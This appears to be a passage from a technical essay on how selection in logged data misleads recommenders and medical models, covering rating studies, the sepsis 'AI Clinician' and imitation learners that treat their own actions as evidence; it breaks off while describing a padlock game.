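The restaurant's log had an outcome for every order, and its good results came entirely from the diners' private knowledge. Logs can also show mostly good outcomes because dissatisfied people don't report theirs, or because a curator removes the failures.

Economists usually analyse choices based on private knowledge with the Roy model, named after A. D. Roy, who in 1951 considered people choosing between hunting and fishing according to which would earn them more. The hunters' average earnings come from people who do better by hunting, so they are a poor guide to what a fisherman would earn if he switched. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model for films, in which each person picks the film they expect to value most. Unlike Roy's hunters, they may be mistaken, and a recommendation works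 by changing what they believe. In this model, a recommendation that leaves the choice unchanged has no value, even if it predicts the person's enjoyment perfectly.

In the Roy model, an option can also look worse in a log than it is. Suppose lovers of spice are easy to please, and the mild dish would satisfy 85% of them rather than 60%. They still do better with the spicy dish, so they mostly order it. The share of the mild dish's customers who are satisfied is then 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.805, but the dish would satisfy 0.825 of all diners. The log understates the mild dish because the diners it is most likely to satisfy usually order the spicy one.

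Selective reporting, by contrast, can inflate the ratings of every dish without changing their order. Suppose the waiter serves the dishes at random, so private knowledge doesn't affect who gets which dish, and that half of the satisfied diners leave a review but only a tenth of the dissatisfied ones do. Out of 200 people served the spicy dish, 110 are satisfied and leave 55 reviews, while 90 are dissatisfied and leave 9, so 86% of the reviews are positive. For the mild dish, 140 satisfied and 60 dissatisfied diners leave 70 and 6 reviews, which are 92% positive. Both figures are well above the true satisfaction rates of 55% and 70%, but the mild dish still ranks higher. The order stays the same whenever the decision to report depends only on how satisfied people are, because the odds of a positive result are multiplied by the same factor for every dish (here, five). The order can reverse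 if people who like spicy food are also unusually keen on writing reviews.

*Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), an analysis of Yelp ratings, gives some evidence of this. Users who had posted fewer than about five ratings mostly averaged five stars, with a second large peak at one star. Among more active users, the averages peaked at four. Occasional reviewers seem to post reviews mainly when they are delighted or furious. But the difference is partly due to the number of ratings, because an average of one or two ratings is more likely to be extreme than an average of fifty.

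Curators select more strictly. A cookbook contains the recipes that worked, and someone collecting demonstrations for a robot may delete the ones in which the expert dropped the cup. If the restaurant's owner keeps only the orders that satisfied people, 415 spicy and 390 mild orders remain. Every remaining order was a success, so nobody can compare the dishes by their results. An imitator that picks the most common order recommends the spicy dish to everyone and satisfies 55% of them.

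Asking every diner for a rating would solve the reporting problem, and keeping the failures would solve the curation problem. Neither would solve the problem of private knowledge, because the misleading 0.83 and 0.78 came from a log with no missing ratings or deleted failures.

### Songs people chose and songs they were given

To measure how much selection of all kinds distorts a real log, researchers need to know how people would rate things they didn't choose. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) measured this distortion among listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service. Listeners could give the song that was playing one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played next.

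The study ran from 22 August to 12 September 2006, and 35,786 people contributed data. Most of the results concern 5,400 of them who had already rated at least ten songs. Each listener rated ten songs that the researchers had drawn at random from a set of 1,000 and provided as thirty-second clips. This produced 54,000 ratings of songs the listeners had not chosen. For comparison, the researchers looked up the ratings these listeners had given to any of the 1,000 songs in normal use.

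Listeners gave four or five stars many times less often to random songs than to songs they chose themselves. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) describes how 2,361 listeners rated both kinds of song. One star was the most common rating for both. Five stars came second for the self-chosen songs, but for the random songs each higher rating was less common than the one below it.

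Statisticians call ratings like the self-chosen ones missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a rating being absent from the log depends on what the rating would have been. Marlin and colleagues asked the listeners about this, and 64.85% agreed that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The researchers also used the two sets of ratings for 400 listeners to estimate how likely a song was to have a rating in the log, given how many stars the listener would award it. The table compares these estimates with the survey answers, treating the five opinions in the survey as the five star levels.

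| Listener's opinion | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that the log has a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 77.6% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64.2% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 36.5% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 72.6% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 93.9% | 22.5% |

By these estimates, a song that a listener would love was 16 times as likely to have a rating as one they would hate. One-star ratings were still the most common in the log, but only because listeners disliked so many of the songs.

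Listeners say they rate the songs they hate almost as readily as the songs they love, which makes sense on a service where a bad rating keeps a song away. The two columns don't match, because a difference between 78% and 94% can't produce a ratio of 16, so most of the selection must happen earlier, in which songs people hear. Saito (2019), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, names two sources of selection in ratings: users' own choices and the system's past recommendations. LaunchCast combined them, since it played music partly based on listeners' earlier ratings. The LaunchCast study measures their joint effect and doesn't show how much of it comes from the listeners' private knowledge.

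Another reason for caution is that people may rate an unfamiliar song lower after thirty seconds than they would after hearing it properly. The researchers checked about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song both in normal use and in the study, and found that the two ratings agreed well. This suggests that the short clips didn't distort ratings of songs people already knew, but it doesn't show the same for unfamiliar songs. Still, the clips seem unlikely to account for such a large difference.

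### How a self-chosen test set hides the problem

Engineers normally test a model on part of the log that they kept out of training. In the restaurant example, they might set aside 200 of the 1,000 orders. A model that predicts 0.83 for spicy orders and 0.78 for mild ones would pass this test, because the same kind of diners placed those 200 orders and the other 800.

*Recommender Systems*, a later paper by Marlin, Zemel and colleagues on the same study, gives an extreme example. Suppose a log contains a rating only if it is five stars. A model trained on the log will predict five stars for everything, and its error on held-out ratings will be zero. But if every unrated item would have received one star, the model's error on those items is the largest possible. This isn't very far from real data, since about 90% of YouTube ratings at the time were the maximum.

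The LaunchCast estimates give a less extreme example. A hypothetical listener would give five stars to 20 songs out of 100 and one star to the other 80. If each five-star song has a 22.5% chance of being rated and each one-star song has a 1.4% chance, the log would contain on average 4.5 five-star ratings and 1.1 one-star ratings. A model that always predicted five stars would be off by an average of 0.8 stars on the logged ratings, but by 3.2 stars over all 100 songs.

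Written as formulas, the two errors are averages over different sets. If $\ell$ is the error for one person and one item, $D$ is the set of all such pairs and $O$ is the set of pairs with a rating in the log, then

$$L_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D} \ell_{u,i} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{log}} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{(u,i)\in O} \ell_{u,i}$$

An engineer who has only the log can calculate the right-hand average, but good recommendations depend on the left-hand average being low. The two are equal in expectation if ratings are missing completely at random. Otherwise they can differ greatly, unless the engineer knows the propensities and uses them to weight the ratings.

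In their first paper, Marlin and colleagues measured how much this matters by training models on about 218,000 self-chosen ratings by 10,000 listeners and testing them on 50,000 ratings of random songs by 5,000 of those listeners. A standard model, which groups listeners with similar tastes and ignores why ratings are missing, was wrong by 1.21 stars on average. When they added the estimated chances from the table above, so that the model treated missing ratings as more likely to be low, the average error fell to 0.71 stars.

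The large improvement in this experiment required new data as well as a better model. The researchers had estimated the chances from about 4,000 random ratings by 400 listeners, which contained information that the much larger set of 218,000 ratings didn't. When the improved model had to learn the chances itself, starting from a prior based on the correct values, it did better than the standard model but never came close to 0.71. It tended to settle on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two. Allowing the standard model to use more groups made it fit the self-chosen ratings more closely but do slightly worse on the random songs.

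### Evidence from films and short videos

Film ratings show a related pattern. In *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation*, Vernade and Cappé (2015) found that films with more ratings also had higher average ratings. This was true in two datasets from MovieLens, a film recommendation website run by university researchers, and in one from Netflix.

They measured the relationship as a slope $a$, where a film with $n_B$ ratings is expected to average $a \ln(n_B/n_A)$ stars higher than one with $n_A$ ratings. The slope was 0.36 for the smaller MovieLens dataset (a million ratings), 0.16 for the larger one (10 million) and 0.09 for Netflix (100 million). A film with twice as many ratings as another would therefore be expected to average about 0.25, 0.11 and 0.06 stars higher, respectively. Among random groups of 100 users, typical slopes were higher, at 0.27 for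 the larger MovieLens dataset and 0.15 for Netflix.

We would expect this if people watch films they think they will like and are often right. But it is much weaker evidence than the LaunchCast study, because nobody rated randomly selected films. Good films may simply attract larger audiences, and Vernade and Cappé warn that the association doesn't imply a direct causal relationship. Their result does show that the number of people who chose something is informative about its quality, and imitation uses that information.

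A dataset with no missing ratings would avoid much of the guesswork. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) came close to building one in *KuaiRec*, using the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They selected 1,411 users and 3,327 short videos, and over 15 days they added the videos each user hadn't yet seen to that user's feed. The resulting dataset covers 99.6% of all user-video pairs, and the rest are missing because some users had blocked certain authors. They counted a user as liking a video if the user spent more than twice its length watching it in total.

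Gao and colleagues then deleted parts of this table to imitate ordinary logs, and tested eight recommenders on what was left. Some of the reduced tables contained a random sample of videos, while others favoured videos that many people liked. A recommender that always chose the most widely liked videos scored well on small samples that favoured such videos, but its scores fell as the researchers restored the missing data. In a more realistic test, where each simulated user could like several videos, the ranking of the eight recommenders changed sharply with the bias of the sample. Filling in the missing values with estimates only partly corrected the rankings.

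These results support the warning about test sets, but they don't repeat the LaunchCast comparison. The researchers created the biased samples themselves, using each video's general popularity, whereas in a real log a person's own expectations influence what they choose. In the more realistic test, having less data also changed the rankings, even when the sample was random.

### What people know that their history doesn't show

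The restaurant example suggested that a long enough history might replace the chooser's private knowledge. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how far this is true for films, using the data that Aridor and colleagues collected on MovieLens. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site showed members film titles and asked those who hadn't seen a film how they expected to rate it. Members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts, but 3,200 members made 26,020 guesses.

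The guesses show selection on expected benefit. Members later rated 10.2% of the unseen films they had expected to give five stars and 0.6% of those they had expected to give one star. MovieLens has no record of what its members watch, so this 17-fold difference may reflect reluctance both to watch bad films and to rate them.

Chen and colleagues then looked at 551 guesses that 277 members had followed with actual ratings at least a day later. They compared the guesses with predictions from MovieLens and from several recommenders they had trained on up to 33 million ratings, including everything each member had rated before the guess. The members' guesses correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the trained recommenders' predictions and 0.34 for those from MovieLens.

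The members may have known that they disliked a film's trailer, or that a trusted friend had loved the film. The recommenders had little of what the members knew. Their predictions, together with other facts about the film and the member, explained only 31% of the variation in the guesses, and the unexplained part still correlated at 0.44 with the later rating. Adding the guess to all of this information reduced the mean squared error in predicting the rating by 26%. A member's earlier guesses about other films were no substitute, so the useful knowledge seems to have been about the particular film. Similarly, no record of Ana's earlier orders would reveal her stomach ache.

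The sample is small and consists of unusually cooperative people who went on to rate the film. Weighting the guesses to resemble those that members never followed with a rating changed the result little. The advantage was also less clear on a task closer to what recommenders do, picking which of two films a member would later rate higher. The guesses were right in 72% of cases and the trained recommenders in 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

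Long histories did close the gap in one group of cases. For 238 of the guesses, the member had rated the film at least a month, and usually several years, before telling MovieLens that they hadn't seen it. These were mostly old and popular films, and the members were among the site's heaviest users, with a median of 1,941 ratings each. Their guesses correlated at 0.67 with their earlier ratings, while the trained recommenders' predictions, made without those ratings, correlated at 0.70 to 0.73.

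## Medical advice learned from doctors' decisions

Treatments in a hospital's log often look worse than they are, because doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, where an indication is a medical reason to give a treatment. Logs of diners picking their own food tend to have the opposite bias, making dishes look better than they are.

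Suppose 1,000 patients have an infection, which is severe in 300 of them. The numbers are invented.

| Infection | Drug | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | yes | 240 | 72 | 30% |
| Severe | no | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Mild | yes | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Mild | no | 600 | 24 | 4% |

Without the column for severity, the log contains 74 deaths among 340 treated patients (22%) and 54 among 660 untreated ones (8%), so the drug seems to more than double the risk of death. The back-door adjustment reverses this:

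$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{drug})) = 0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.104$$

$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{no drug})) = 0.3 \times 0.50 + 0.7 \times 0.04 = 0.178$$

Like the diners, these doctors select on expected benefit. They mostly give the drug to severely ill patients, because it saves 20 of every 100 of them and only 2 of every 100 others. The bias changes direction because the log records how people fared rather than how much the option helped them. Spice lovers, who gain the most from the spicy dish, are also its happiest customers. Severely ill patients gain the most from the drug, but even with it they are more likely to die than people with a mild infection. The covariance in the formula from the restaurant example is therefore negative, and the survival rate among the drug's recorded users is 11 percentage points lower than the rate if everyone received the drug.

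Without the severity column, a system that ranks the options by their results recommends withholding the drug from everyone, because untreated patients had better outcomes. A system that copies the doctors' most common choice recommends the same, because they withheld the drug from 66% of patients. Following this advice would raise the death rate from 12.8% under the doctors to 17.8%. With the column restored, the copying system treats all the severe cases and none of the mild ones, and 11.8% of patients die. This is slightly better than the doctors' result because the system treats the 60 severe cases they left untreated.

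In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions to the prediction all came from drugs, including several for cancer and one (ondansetron) for the nausea that chemotherapy causes. These drugs are good predictors because doctors give them to people who are very ill with cancer. Withholding the ondansetron would make the patient feel sick without lowering the risk of readmission.

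### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The same paper describes a better-known case, in which good treatment made a dangerous condition look safe. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the network had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

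Another method in the comparison produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real and arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

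The rule accurately forecasts deaths under the care that hospitals were giving. The decision about admission depends instead on P(death | asthma, do(treat as an outpatient)). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. A hospital that used the model to send home anyone whose predicted risk was below 6% would send the asthmatic patients home, and their death rate would rise fivefold. Testing the model on held-out patients wouldn't reveal the danger, because the asthmatic patients in the test set also received intensive care.

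The model's inputs here lack the treatment, which comes between the asthma and the outcome, whereas the log in the infection example lacked the reason for the treatment. Adding a column for intensive care would help only if the hospitals had sometimes sent similar asthmatic patients home. Caruana notes in his slides that collecting the right data for asthma would be unethical, since it would mean withholding care from people known to need it.

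An insurer could still use the pattern unchanged to forecast deaths under existing care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract about the same work, describes the pattern as "not necessarily right or wrong".

The researchers never put the neural networks into use, though people sometimes tell this story as if the model had harmed patients. They went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but allowed them to correct the weight on asthma by hand. They could have repaired the networks for asthma as well, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive care, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk.

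This worry proved reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.86% of whom had died. It was at least as accurate as the other methods they tried, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect these patterns have the same explanation. Patients without a recorded blood urea test had a lower predicted risk too, but apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy, not because skipping it makes anyone safer.

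A readable model makes such patterns easier to find, but reviewers still have to know which ones are dangerous. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. It is less obvious what to do about chest pain, and reviewers would probably miss a harmful pattern that looks sensible.

### The AI Clinician

Some models of patient records, such as Epic's, are presented only as forecasting tools. The AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, instead recommends treatments.

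Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat the infection and support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The best doses are uncertain, and practice varies widely.

The researchers trained the system on records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital. They recorded 48 variables for each patient in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours, and grouped the results into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The researchers estimated from the records how often each action moved patients from one state to another, then calculated which actions would maximise survival at 90 days. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy that maximises a reward. The system goes beyond imitating doctors because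 it uses outcomes, but it could choose only among actions that doctors had taken fairly often.

The researchers then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals. On a scale from -100 to 100, where higher values mean better survival, they estimated the value of the learned policy at 84.5 and the doctors' policy at 56.9. The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the learned policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones.

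Nobody had treated a patient according to this policy, so the researchers had to estimate its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the policy's recommendations:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad\qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

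Here $G_i$ is the result for patient $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ are the patient's state and treatment at step $t$. The new policy gives that treatment with probability $\pi$, and doctors give it with probability $\mu$. The symbol $\prod_t$ multiplies the ratios for all the steps.

If the new policy always picks a single dose at each step, a patient whose doctor gave a different dose even once gets zero weight. Analysts can soften this by letting the policy vary a little. Suppose doctors agree with the policy half the time, independently at each step. Over 14 steps, about the average length in the training data, only one patient in 16,384 would match throughout, or about five of the 79,073. Real agreement isn't independent from step to step, so more patients match than this. But the estimate can still depend on a small group of patients who may be unlike the rest.

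### Giving nobody any drugs

Critics of the AI Clinician found that a policy of giving no one fluids or vasopressors usually had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed and explained that the method evaluates this policy only on the healthiest patients, because it discards everyone who received either treatment. Confounding by indication therefore also distorts the evaluation.

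The AI Clinician's developers argued that their policy didn't benefit from the same bias, because a policy that did would mostly recommend no drugs, and theirs recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This shows that the AI Clinician differs from the no-drug policy, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were otherwise like those whose treatment didn't.

The published figures give some reason to doubt that patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations were comparable to other patients. Patients received a vasopressor dose very close to the recommended one 58% of the time. They received no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the system recommended none 70% of the time, so both doses were zero at least 53% of the time. If these percentages cover the same hours, about nine in ten of the close matches were cases where both doses were zero. Patients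 in such cases are less ill on average, which could explain much of the lower mortality seen when doses matched.

The reply also includes a check on the model of how patients move between states. The researchers simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and found a mortality rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. Like the close agreement in Epic's simulations, this is good evidence that the model can forecast the results of ordinary care, but it provides little evidence about what would happen under different care.

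According to a reply to a question about rare treatments, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, at most 5% had received it, so the recommendations there overlap little with what doctors did.

Another exchange concerned a patient whose blood pressure stayed very low for more than ten hours while doctors barely increased the vasopressor. The critics had used this case to show how their own version of the system behaved. Komorowski and colleagues objected, fairly, that the critics could not prove anything about the original system from one patient and a different model. They added that external factors probably explained the doctors' unusual decision. This is very plausible, but it is a problem for their method, which assumes that the recorded variables capture the factors that influence both treatment and survival.

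They also stressed that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready as a medical device". The original paper had likewise called for prospective trials. Reinforcement learning has worked well in games such as Go. Sontag points out that in these games a program has all the relevant information and can try any policy in a simulator, but neither is true in hospitals.

Sontag's slides suggest also estimating what would have happened to particular patients under a new policy and comparing the estimates with their full medical records. In one example, a model estimated that only one patient in the test set would have died under the new policy, and that most of those who actually died would have lived. Critical illness is so deadly that this result is more a reason to suspect the model than to trust the policy.

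Other papers have nonetheless cited large estimates of this kind. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to a system based on the AI Clinician, cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. It also calls the effect of treatments on individual sepsis patients "largely unknowable", which makes such an estimate very hard to check.

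### What physicians do with imperfect advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), a later study, examines how advice from a different sepsis model affects decisions. The model, trained on 21,065 patients, finds earlier patients similar to the current one, estimates mortality under twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and recommends the combination with the lowest estimate.

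On 6,928 other patients, the system scored an estimated 2.97 points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), on a scale that combines survival with changes in the severity of illness. Among patients for whom the plausible treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors, although this result was uncertain (-4.21 to 1.83). Its advantage was significantly smaller for these patients than for the others. It also did relatively badly for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, but not for severely ill patients in general. We might expect this if difficult cases have fewer close matches in the log and depend more on information that isn't in it. The overall advantage also deserves some doubt, because weighted importance sampling is the method that favoured giving nobody any drugs.

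The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six written descriptions of complex cases. Each physician decided one case without advice and the others with one of three types of advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice | Optimal decisions they made |
|---|---|---|
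| No advice | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. In the notation used earlier, E[Y | do(recommend a)] was much higher than E[Y | do(a)]. Whether or not the recommended treatment was good, they chose exactly that treatment more often than unaided physicians did (27% of the time compared with 8%). But when the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one, which was often optimal. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

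There is only weak evidence that bad advice is harmless, or even useful, to experts. The improvement over no advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was clearly significant. The expert ratings also measure agreement with five specialists, not survival, so a mistake that the specialists share would count as a good decision. A patient who receives the same advice without a physician has much less chance of improving on it.

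### Copying the best doctor

A more recent proposal returns to imitation but tries to choose which clinicians to imitate. In *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning*, Knecht, Zink and colleagues (2025) argue that most of what clinicians know comes from practice and is never written in textbooks, so that in healthcare "actions are the primary repository of knowledge". They describe a large clinical behavioural model, a sequence model that predicts a clinician's next actions, such as ordering a blood test or a scan.

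By itself, this model would copy average practice. To turn it into advice, they propose estimating which doctor gets the best outcomes for each type of patient. They would then train the model further on that doctor's decisions and recommend what it predicts the doctor would do. The inference depends mainly on three assumptions:

- Patients with the same recorded history reach different doctors as if at random. (Economists would call the doctor an instrument.)
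- Each doctor under comparison has treated enough patients of each type.
- Doctors affect the outcome only through actions in the record.

The random assignment makes this approach appealing. In an emergency department, who treats a patient may depend mostly on who is on shift, but the treatment depends heavily on how ill the patient is. Researchers can therefore compare doctors fairly even when a fair comparison of treatments is impossible. The approach also addresses one weakness of the case for copying, which is that it assumes the choosers were competent. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that several doctors often treat the same patient, which complicates the comparison, and that a doctor's manner may matter without appearing in the record.

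From these assumptions they conclude that following the best doctor's learned policy would give the same expected outcomes as sending patients to that doctor. This follows only if the record also contains whatever the doctor was responding to. Suppose a doctor in the infection example can recognise a severe case at a glance, and gives the drug to every severe case and nobody else. Patients reach her at random, she has treated many of them, and she affects their survival only through the drug, which is recorded. Her patients' death rate is 11.8%, compared with 12.8% for other doctors' patients, so the method correctly identifies her as the better doctor.

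If severity isn't in the record, however, a model trained on her decisions learns only that she treats 30% of patients. Treating a random 30% leads to a death rate of

$$0.3 \times 0.104 + 0.7 \times 0.178 = 0.156$$

and picking her most common choice, which is no drug, leads to 17.8%. Both are worse than ordinary care. Like the stock trader's gift for timing, the doctor's skill lies in matching the action to facts that the model never sees. This is an awkward problem for a proposal about tacit knowledge, since experts who can't explain how they know something may well be relying on cues that nobody writes down. Richer records would reduce the problem, and Knecht and colleagues are working to add images and clinical notes.

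Their experiment tests only how well a model predicts actions. They trained a fairly small model on 180,000 visits to a San Francisco emergency department by patients with one of six common complaints, such as chest pain or fever. Its inputs were the earlier actions in each visit, without test results or vital signs. The model's ten or so most probable actions included at least one that clinicians took next in 21% of cases with short histories and 55% of cases with the longest ones. The median correct action ranked above 89% of the roughly 900 options, which leaves nearly a hundred ranked higher. They report no comparison with ranking the actions by how common they are, so it's hard to tell how much the model learned about individual patients. They also haven't yet identified the best doctors, trained the model on any one doctor's decisions, or measured what would happen to patients whose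 clinicians followed its advice.

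## When the imitator treats its own actions as evidence

A model that copies a skilled doctor without seeing what she saw will make worse decisions than she does. If it makes several decisions in a row, it can also go wrong because each decision becomes part of the history from which it predicts the next one. Every action in its training log came from someone who knew things the log omits, so the model treats its own guesses as if an informed person had made them, and therefore as evidence about facts it never observed. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

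### The prize and the frog

The simplest example is a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box. The log records which box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew beforehand.

The expert always wins, and in the log she opens box 1 half the time and box 2 the other half. A model trained on this log correctly predicts that she will open each box with probability 1/2, and that once she has opened box 1, she is certain to find a prize.

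Now suppose the model plays by itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it samples a box from its own predictions. The chance of a prize is 1/2, but the model again predicts one with certainty, as the stock trader's imitator did. If $a$ is the choice of a box, then

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The mistake lies in what the model infers about the hidden fact. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact (here, which box has the prize) and $o$ for what the model observes after acting. Conditioning on the action and treating it as an intervention give different probabilities for $\theta$:

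$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, we calculate the product for each possible value of $\theta$ and divide each product by their sum. The only difference is whether the product includes the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert takes action $a$ when the hidden fact is $\theta$. We include it when the expert acts, because her choice depended on $\theta$, and leave it out when the model acts, because the model chose without knowing $\theta$. A system can therefore learn about $\theta$ from the effects of its own actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

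Choosing the right formula requires knowing whether the hidden fact came before the action, and the log can't show that. Suppose a host waits for the player to pick a box and then puts the prize in it. This game would produce exactly the same log, but the model's prediction of a prize every time would be correct.

Engineers who design conventional controllers rarely meet this problem. They treat the controller's actions as inputs from outside the model, which amounts to leaving out $P(a \mid \theta)$. Sequence models are prone to the error because they handle actions and observations in the same way, as items to predict. (Ortega and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the brain avoids a similar confusion by sending its sensory system a copy of each motor command, and that this is why people can't tickle themselves.)

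In the game with the boxes, the mistake comes too late to matter, because the model has already chosen. It does harm when there are more decisions to make. Take the restaurant with the spicy dish and the mild one, and suppose that an app orders for a new diner. Half of all diners love spice. The app samples the spicy dish, and she isn't satisfied, which happens to 10% of spice lovers who eat it and 80% of other diners. Because the app picked the dish, the probability that she loves spice is now

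$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.11$$

An app that treats the order as her own choice instead raises its estimate that she loves spice from 0.50 to 0.53, even though she disliked the meal. That estimate would be right for a diner who ordered the spicy dish herself and disliked it. The app would then order the spicy dish again with probability 0.52, when the right probability for an imitator is 0.19.

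If the app only recommends a dish and the diner can decline, her acceptance is some evidence of her taste, though usually weaker evidence than an order she thought of herself. A model can account for this difference only if the log records which orders followed a recommendation.

### Odds that double after a loss

Ortega and colleagues use a five-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with five levers, or arms, to show how the error builds up over time. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator sees its own past picks and their payouts but doesn't know which arm is best. The researchers calculated the imitator's predictions directly from these probabilities rather than training a network, so poor training can't explain its mistakes.

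Suppose the imitator's first pick is arm 3, and it pays nothing. A loss is evidence against arm 3, because the best arm loses 25% of the time and the others lose 75% of the time. This should cut the odds of arm 3 being best, relative to any other arm, to a third. But an imitator that treats the pick as the expert's also multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the odds change by a factor of

$$6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$$

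After a loss on arm 3, the imitator's estimate of the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%. Each further loss on arm 3 doubles the odds again, and each win multiplies them by 18, so only picks of other arms can lower them.

Ortega and colleagues ran the imitator for twenty rounds, three times with each method. When it conditioned on its past picks, it settled on the best arm in only one run. In another run it chose arm 3, a wrong arm, nineteen times and won only five times, and in the remaining run it settled on arm 2, which was also wrong. When it treated its past picks as interventions, it tried at least four of the five arms in every run and picked the best arm 14 times out of 15 in the last five rounds of the three runs.

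Three short runs are little more than an illustration. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem on a larger scale in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They varied how often the expert made mistakes and how reliable the payouts were, running 100 trials of 2,000 rounds for each setting. The imitator that treated its picks as interventions matched the expert wherever the payouts carried any information. The one that conditioned on its picks matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it kept repeating its random first pick despite 2,000 rounds of feedback, and that pick was right one time in five.

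The calculation for a single loss suggests why there is a boundary. If the best arm paid 95% of the time and the others 5%, a loss would multiply the odds by 6 × 1/19, or about 0.3, and the imitator would soon drop a bad arm. But if the expert also picked the best arm 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the factor of 6 would become 96, and a loss would again raise the odds, this time fivefold. So a better expert can make the imitator worse. Consistent with this, conditioning worked over a wider range of payouts in Swamy and colleagues' trials when the expert made more mistakes.

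### A padlock with five unknown switches

Douglas and colleagues looked for self-delusion in a trained network. They invented a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code, flipping one switch per turn. The switches start in random positions. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code and flipped only the switches that were wrong, so they always opened the padlock within 15 moves.

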